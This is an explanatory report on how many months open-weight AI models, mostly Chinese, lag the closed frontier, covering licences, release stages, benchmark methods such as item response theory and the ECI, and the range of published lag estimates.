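# How far open-weight and low-cost AI models trail the frontier, and what the lag means for markets and policy

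## Closed, open-weight and low-cost models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers and a program that runs it. The companies with the most capable models, which at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep that file on their own servers and charge for access. Other developers, most of them Chinese, let anyone download theirs. The downloadable models trail the leading ones by three to ten months, according to careful estimates for 2026, and usually cost less to use. This lag limits how long the leading companies can charge a premium and how much time governments can gain by restricting a dangerous capability.

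A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. The term usually covers only models the public can use, although developers often have stronger ones in-house.

### Weights, tokens and training

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*, also called parameters. When a user types a question, the program multiplies and adds using these numbers to produce an answer one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Companies charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. *Kimi K3* (2026), which announces a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

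Buyers care about *cost per task*, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. A low token price alone therefore does not make a task cheap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote about 43,000 tokens per test task, compared with 26,000 for its predecessor. At the usual price of $4.40 per million tokens, GLM-5.2's output costs about 19 cents per task. OpenAI charged $30 per million for GPT-5.5, which would have had to finish the same task in about 6,300 tokens to match that cost.

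Developers set a model's weights by training it. The training program processes trillions of tokens of text, predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per token for every weight in use. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, uses 32 billion at a time, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. That works out to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

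The result predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code, use tools and refuse some requests, partly by rewarding successful attempts. It can account for the whole difference between two versions of a model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 (August 2026) on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training.

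Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks become outdated quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone writes a test that separates the models of the day, developers work on it until nearly all of the models score near the top, and then everyone stops caring about it. Grade-school word problems helped define the state of the art in 2023, while today's tests require a model to work for hours in a software project.

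### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Customers use a *closed model* through an app or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to a server, which returns an answer, and the weights stay under the developer's control. Some developers also let customers adapt a model through the API without seeing its weights.

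This arrangement lets the developer refuse a customer, monitor for abuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 became unavailable, then returned for a set of American organisations after the government approved. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction, and once its weights were public, no government order to Z.ai could have disabled copies already downloaded.

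An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who release weights lose the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. Z.ai, which publishes weights itself, co-wrote the framework and so is acknowledging limits on its own control. A company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision, because copies survive even after websites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their models, take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot make users install a corrected version, whereas they can easily update a closed model. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, including to strip out its safeguards.

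Developers who release a model's weights keep some control over its use through the licence. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and sell Kimi K3 free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the display rule, so Moonshot has since moved to claim a share of what large hosting companies earn from its work. Z.ai asks for much less in releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence for free software. Developers can enforce such terms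 against companies that a court can reach, but they can do little about an anonymous user with a copy of the weights.

Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with what you need to rebuild it, but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases in 2026 and found that none disclosed its data in the detail the formal definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

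People can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. The largest ones need far more hardware than a household or small firm owns, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 warns that "downloadable" is a long way from "runs at home". Other companies therefore host the models and sell access through their own APIs. Willison found nine providers offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, almost all at the same price. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model, except that several sellers offer the identical product and none of them can take it off the market.

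Low cost and openness are separate properties. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both closed, to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Kimi K3 is open, but its output on Moonshot's own service costs more than three times as much as GLM-5.2's.

### How a capability spreads

A new capability usually exists for some time before the public hears of it. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI.

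The next step may be to limit access to chosen customers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the group at roughly 50 organisations, with about 150 more to join from June. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Also in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a closed service available to the public.

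Anthropic did not publish the weights of Fable 5, but Moonshot trained a different model, Kimi K3, that could do many of the same things. In July K3 came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, though Moonshot conceded that it trailed overall. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that an independent British test put K3's hacking ability far behind that of the frontier models. Skills therefore reach open-weight models at different times, and the one that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back did not become downloadable along with the rest.

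Once weights are public, competing hosts can offer the model cheaply. The last stage is a model that fits on one graphics card, or GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, and this again tends to take a new, smaller model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs fast on a good home computer. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, so it can fit on a single data-centre GPU but not on a gaming card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer cards matched frontier performance within a year.

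Developers often skip or shorten stages. When Amazon announced its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, it offered the model both for download and as a hosted service, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Z.ai gave paying subscribers GLM-5.2 three days before everyone else could download it. A capability can also stop short of public release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its current flagship. The public version solves 81% of the problems on one of the company's hacking tests, while a version without that restriction solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So open-weight developers, too, can have stronger models internally than the ones they publish.

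### The open-weight releases, 2023 to 2026

| Weights public | Model | Developer | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta (US) | 70 billion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 405 billion |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | about 0.7 trillion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | about 0.7 trillion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion |
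| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| 5 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |

Cloutier and colleagues consider Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier, though it did not come very close. They averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks of the period, with the best result on each set at 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 scored 86 a year later, and by the end of 2024 DeepSeek V3, at 94.1, had nearly matched GPT-4o, at 95.5.

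By then OpenAI had moved on to *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's first. The release briefly put the DeepSeek app ahead of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) argues that it also set off a wave of open-weight work across China. Until then, Meta's Llama had been the best-known open family. American companies, including OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, kept publishing weights through 2025, but none of their models was as good as the top Chinese ones. By late April 2026, the three leading open-weight models came from Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

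Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with some changes to its architecture and much more post-training. Moonshot released it on its API on 24 October, Beijing time, and posted the weights twelve days later, on 5 November. Some reports give both dates as a day earlier because it was still the previous day in the Americas.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December in a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). When Moonshot released the weights, K3.1 Pro placed first among open models but only thirteenth among all models in a ranking based on people's sessions with AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), IT之家 reported.

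Chinese models also dominate the use of open models, at least on OpenRouter. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Because OpenRouter is a marketplace built for switching between models, its customers may be more interested than most in cheaper alternatives, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

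### Chinese versus American, open versus closed

Writers often treat "how far is China behind?" and "how far are open models behind?" as one question. At the end of 2026 the two have nearly the same answer, because both compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open ones, which are Chinese. Many other models break this pattern. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its Qwen family but kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed, according to Understanding AI. Z.ai has also kept GLM-5V-Turbo, which handles images, closed. Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss are American models with open weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

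The gap between open and closed models and the gap between Chinese and American models can move separately, and they have. In July 2024 the leading open model was Meta's Llama 3.1, so the gap between open and closed models was between American companies. In autumn 2026, K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was out for twelve days before anyone outside Moonshot could download it, so it could narrow the gap between the countries in October but the gap between open and closed models only in November. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, open models would fall further behind but China would not. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, open models would catch up, again without changing China's position.

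Which gap matters depends on the decision being made. A government that restricts chip exports to China needs to compare the countries' models. A security team worried about tools that no developer can switch off needs to look at open models, wherever they come from. Understanding AI found that some organisations cannot use Chinese models at all, for branding or compliance reasons. They cannot use a Chinese model even on an American company's servers, so the lag that matters to them is that of the best open model from another country.

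## What it means to be "months behind"

Progress on a test can be plotted as two lines over time, one showing the score of the best closed model that the public could use on each date and the other showing the score of the best open-weight model. Each line stays flat until a developer releases something better, then steps up. The open-weight line sits below the closed line and to its right. The *score gap* is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date, in the test's units. The *lag* is the horizontal distance between them at a given score, measured as the number of months from the day a closed model first reached that score to the day an open-weight model did.

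*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, and that interval is the lag. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60, nine points higher.

To convert a score gap into a lag in months, you need to know how fast the closed frontier is improving. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. An eight-point gap is about seven months of progress at the faster pace and sixteen months at the slower one. If the frontier speeds up, the score gap can widen while the lag shrinks.

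### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it passed several of the same score levels across benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by people who run one of them, counts each case as a lag of 4.3 months, the time between the two releases.

That figure can describe two different lags, depending on which of the two dates it is measured from. From September 2024, the *forward-looking lag* is how long open models would take to match o1-preview, which nobody could know until January 2025. From January 2025, the *backward-looking lag* is how long ago closed models first matched R1, which anyone with a list of scores and release dates could work out immediately.

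The two measures usually differ on any given day because they concern different levels of capability. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already replaced o1-preview with the full o1. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and R1 at 139.7. The first open-weight model in its data to pass o1 was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, on 25 July 2025. So on the day of R1's release, open models were 4.3 months behind looking back and, as it turned out, 6.1 months behind looking forward.

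Even the backward-looking figure is less definite than it seems, because closed models improve in steps and an open model usually scores between two closed models. R1 scored above o1-preview and below o1. Its lag is 4.3 months if dated from o1-preview, the older model it had passed, and 1.1 months if dated from o1, the first closed model to match or beat its score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, which fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Another method is to draw a smooth trend line through each group's best models and measure the gap between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. Trend lines treat leader and follower alike and show whether the gap is growing, but the result depends on the type of curve, and the smoothing hides any sudden change of pace.

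An advantage of the bracket is that small changes in a model's score usually don't affect it. scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch later put it at 157.3, which is still between the same two closed models, so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The forward-looking lag for today's frontier can only be forecast. scaling01 estimated Claude Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and extended the trend of Chinese models to that level, which it reached in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's own, steeper trend gave 8.6 months. Both are well above K3's backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Extrapolations like these can miss badly. One that Dborin used for a headline in *Prediction* had an open model reaching the frontier on 3 December 2026. In late November, the best closed model scored 65 on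 the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

Averaging the time open models took to match each level that closed models reached in a given period understates the lag for recent periods, so open models always appear to be catching up. Levels that no open model has matched yet have no lag to include in the average, and they are disproportionately the ones that take longest to match. Suppose open models match half of all levels after three months and the other half after nine. Six months after closed models reach a batch of new levels, open models will have matched only the first half, and the average lag will be three months instead of six.

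*How far behind are open models?* avoids this by dating each lag to when an open model closed it, so a ten-month gap enters the record when it ends, alongside shorter ones. The result can look odd. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could appear ten months behind on one benchmark when its score suggested a smaller lag. The reply was that K2.5 as a whole was closer than that, but one of the score levels it crossed had gone unmatched by open models for about ten months.

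The method still has two weaknesses. If open models stopped improving, they would cross no new thresholds, so the method would record nothing while the true lag kept growing. Luck also skews the results, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored unusually well by chance. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck, and the method overestimates the lag.

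### Putting different tests on one scale

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to track the progress of both frontier models and the models trailing them, so an index combines many. The simplest way is a weighted average, but someone has to choose the weights. scaling01 complains that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and that the index ignores how hard each benchmark is.

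*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses the simplest version in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

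p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to each of five subject areas, so an area with many tasks does not dominate.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales its scores so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 3^(460/200), or 12, times V4 Pro's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the scale as a tenfold rise in odds per 400 points, which agrees up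 to rounding.

How much this matters depends on the task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, and 58% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time. But on a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than five percentage points, so easy benchmarks show little difference between them. Both models scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, for example. The ratio applies to single tasks, not whole benchmarks, which mix tasks that both models find easy with tasks that neither can do. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, a ratio of only about 4 to 1 when calculated the same way.

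The ECI belongs to the same family. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single unit, so Epoch can use overall scores without knowing which questions a model got right. Epoch can also place two models on one scale when they were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

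The extra term α is a slope that measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and it differs for each benchmark. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. So an ECI gap, unlike a CAISI gap, does not always change the odds by the same factor. Eight points multiply the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

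*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method, which uses no information about dates or computing power. The frontier's steady rise over time is therefore a finding, not something built into the index. The point scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

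Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the scale to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. In October 2025, Epoch described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 data those models are less than 3 points apart.

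One good reason to measure the lag in months rather than points is that months depend less on how an index spaces its scores. Stretching or compressing the scale without reordering the models doesn't change the date on which a closed model first reached a given level. A lag measured by matching one model to another therefore stays the same, though a lag estimated from fitted trend lines may change. Points also can't be compared across indexes. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on Artificial Analysis' index and by 6.6 on the ECI, but the similarity is a coincidence.

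### Four months, six months or eight

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months so far that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI to date and found the last day on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since then, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

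Epoch uses a *bootstrap* to decide whether one model is significantly better than another. It draws benchmark scores at random from its collection with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all, and then refits the index. It repeats this many times. If the open model comes out ahead of the older closed one in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's point estimate (its single best-guess score) to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

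The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same analysis therefore seems to support three different lags. The scores that Epoch used show how the three are consistent.

| Release date | Model | Access | ECI in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
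| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | closed | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 157.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | closed | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 was the best open model from 20 April until the end of the period. By the stricter rule, the closed leader last scored no higher than K2.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, although neither score had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Epoch's average includes these waits between releases, while an estimate based only on release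 day measures the lag at its lowest.

Under the 5% rule, accepting slightly less certainty can move the matching date past an entire frontier release. The uncertainty ranges of K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily. If K2.6 wins one sample in twenty against Gemini 3 Pro, its matching date moves forward to 10 December, the day before GPT-5.2 Pro was released, and the lag on K2.6's release day falls to 4.3 months. If it wins that often against GPT-5.2 Pro too, the date moves to 4 February and the lag falls to two and a half months.

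GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and GPT-5.5 followed 259 days later, or about eight and a half months. For the first 103 of those days, no closed model surpassed the level that K2.6, an open model slightly better than GPT-5, would later reach. The lag of an open model at that level starts only after those 103 days. That leaves 156 days, or about five months, which is almost exactly how far behind K2.6 was when GPT-5.5 came out.

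All three figures are correct, but six months describes the lag best. The 5% rule favours the open model, especially when Epoch knows little about it. With very few scores, an open model could appear to have caught up simply because its uncertainty range was so wide. That bias is acceptable for someone planning defences, who needs to know when a capability might already be available, but it makes four months too short for a typical case. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low for other reasons too, including that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

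### Hard cases

An open model can trail overall and still lead on one test. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked first in Frontend Code Arena, which compares models at building web pages, and third on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Interconnects. On FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, scaling01 found it still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. By the definition, K3 had no lag on web pages and a lag of more than seven months on this kind of math. Any overall lag therefore depends on which tests the index includes. The ECI, for example, leaves out K3's best result because Epoch accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings like Frontend Code Arena.

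Counting benchmark wins does not help much in measuring the lag. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 was 37 days old, so if K3 had matched it, the lag would have been about five weeks. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares individual models instead of using an overall index. It looks for the earlier closed model with the results closest to the open model's, and reports the time between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches GLM-5.2 to a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and to one released nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. This method is easy to understand and shows that the lag depends on the task, but it works only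 if a suitable closed model exists and AISI has tested it.

The lag is also harder to measure when a developer announces a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, the lag is 4.4 months by the first date and 4.7 by the second. The second is right for open-weight models, because until then K3 was a closed model that Moonshot had promised to open. The same applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had already passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

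An eleven-day wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights hardly matters, but the wait can be much longer. The analyst firm RedMonk finds that the wait is growing overall and that commercial reasons are replacing safety reviews as the cause, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's 96 days after the announcement. Some estimates put the entire lag at about three months, so a comparison that uses announcement dates for some models and weight-release dates for others can be badly wrong.

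When a frontier model is never released to the public, it is unclear which date to measure the lag from. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners from 7 April. Epoch later scored GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy from 23 April, slightly above the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Mythos. Depending on which of these dates is used, the lag for that level changes by up to two months. The choice did not affect K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was far below Mythos's level, but it will affect the lag of the first open model to reach that level. Estimates usually count from public release, which suits a buyer comparing products. A government that wants to know how long a capability has existed before it becomes downloadable should count from an earlier date.

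A new top-scoring closed model widens the score gap overnight, which headlines sometimes report as open models falling far behind, but its effect on the lag depends on how the lag is measured. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6, the gap on the ECI grew from 6.1 points to 7.8. K2.6's backward-looking lag grew by only those three days, because the release didn't change the date on which closed models had passed K2.6's level. The forward-looking lag can jump, because open models now have a higher level to reach. An estimate from trend lines can also jump, because the new model changes the slope of the closed models' trend line.

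Revising an index can change every model's score at once. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* compared Claude Fable 5.2's 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. Stronger American models accounted for part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one of how often a model makes things up. Such a revision can change the order of the models, and even the date on which a closed model first matched K3.1 Pro. yaroslavvb's tracker avoids this problem by scoring every model, old or new, on one version of the index. That makes recent lags comparable, but the models of 2023 score so low on today's tests that their order is mostly noise.

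## Estimates of the overall lag

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the closed frontier. Estimates of two to five months come mostly from indexes that give public benchmarks the most weight. Estimates of six to ten months rely more on *held-out benchmarks*, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI's first report on the lag, published in November 2024, found that it ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. A year later, Epoch AI used its new index, the ECI, to calculate an average lag of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Much of that drop must come from the change of method, because the two studies cover some of the same years. The later study treats a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points,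 counts as matching GPT-4, with 126. Even by that generous rule, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B, however, was level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, or six months by its stricter rule. The rise from its older estimate of three months is weak evidence that open models were falling behind, because the two averages were calculated differently. The older one averaged the lag over capability levels that open models had already matched, which leaves out the newest levels, while the 2026 one averaged it over days. Four months is also well inside the older estimate's confidence interval.

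In the latest estimate, Sebastian Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index v1, according to Head Topics. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grew to 93 because no better open model came out in the next 29 days.

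Mozilla used results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, using data up to 1 September 2026, estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach the same length 4.4 months later. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to match particular closed ones on four benchmarks of agent work. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

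The longer estimates come from CAISI, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, and from the 17-benchmark study *How far behind are open models?*, which found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Published | Source | Basis | Lag in months |
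|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI's first report | single benchmarks | 5 to 22 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro; 16 benchmarks, 35 models | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
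| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2; Artificial Analysis index v4.1 | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2; public and held-out benchmarks | 6 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | four agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | METR task lengths | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Raschka, via Head Topics | Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 | 3 |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

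DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. By the company's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and reported on 1 May that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
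|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held-out) | software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |

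V4 Pro stays within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks and beats it on four. Those results alone would support DeepSeek's assessment. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the last three, none of which are in DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each here, so those two benchmarks and PortBench carry half the weight in V4 Pro's overall score.

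So the dispute is about which tests should count, not whether DeepSeek's results are real. CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One can also arrive at two months without relying on DeepSeek. Using scores from Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb matches V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released 2.2 months earlier. That is the smallest lag in that record.

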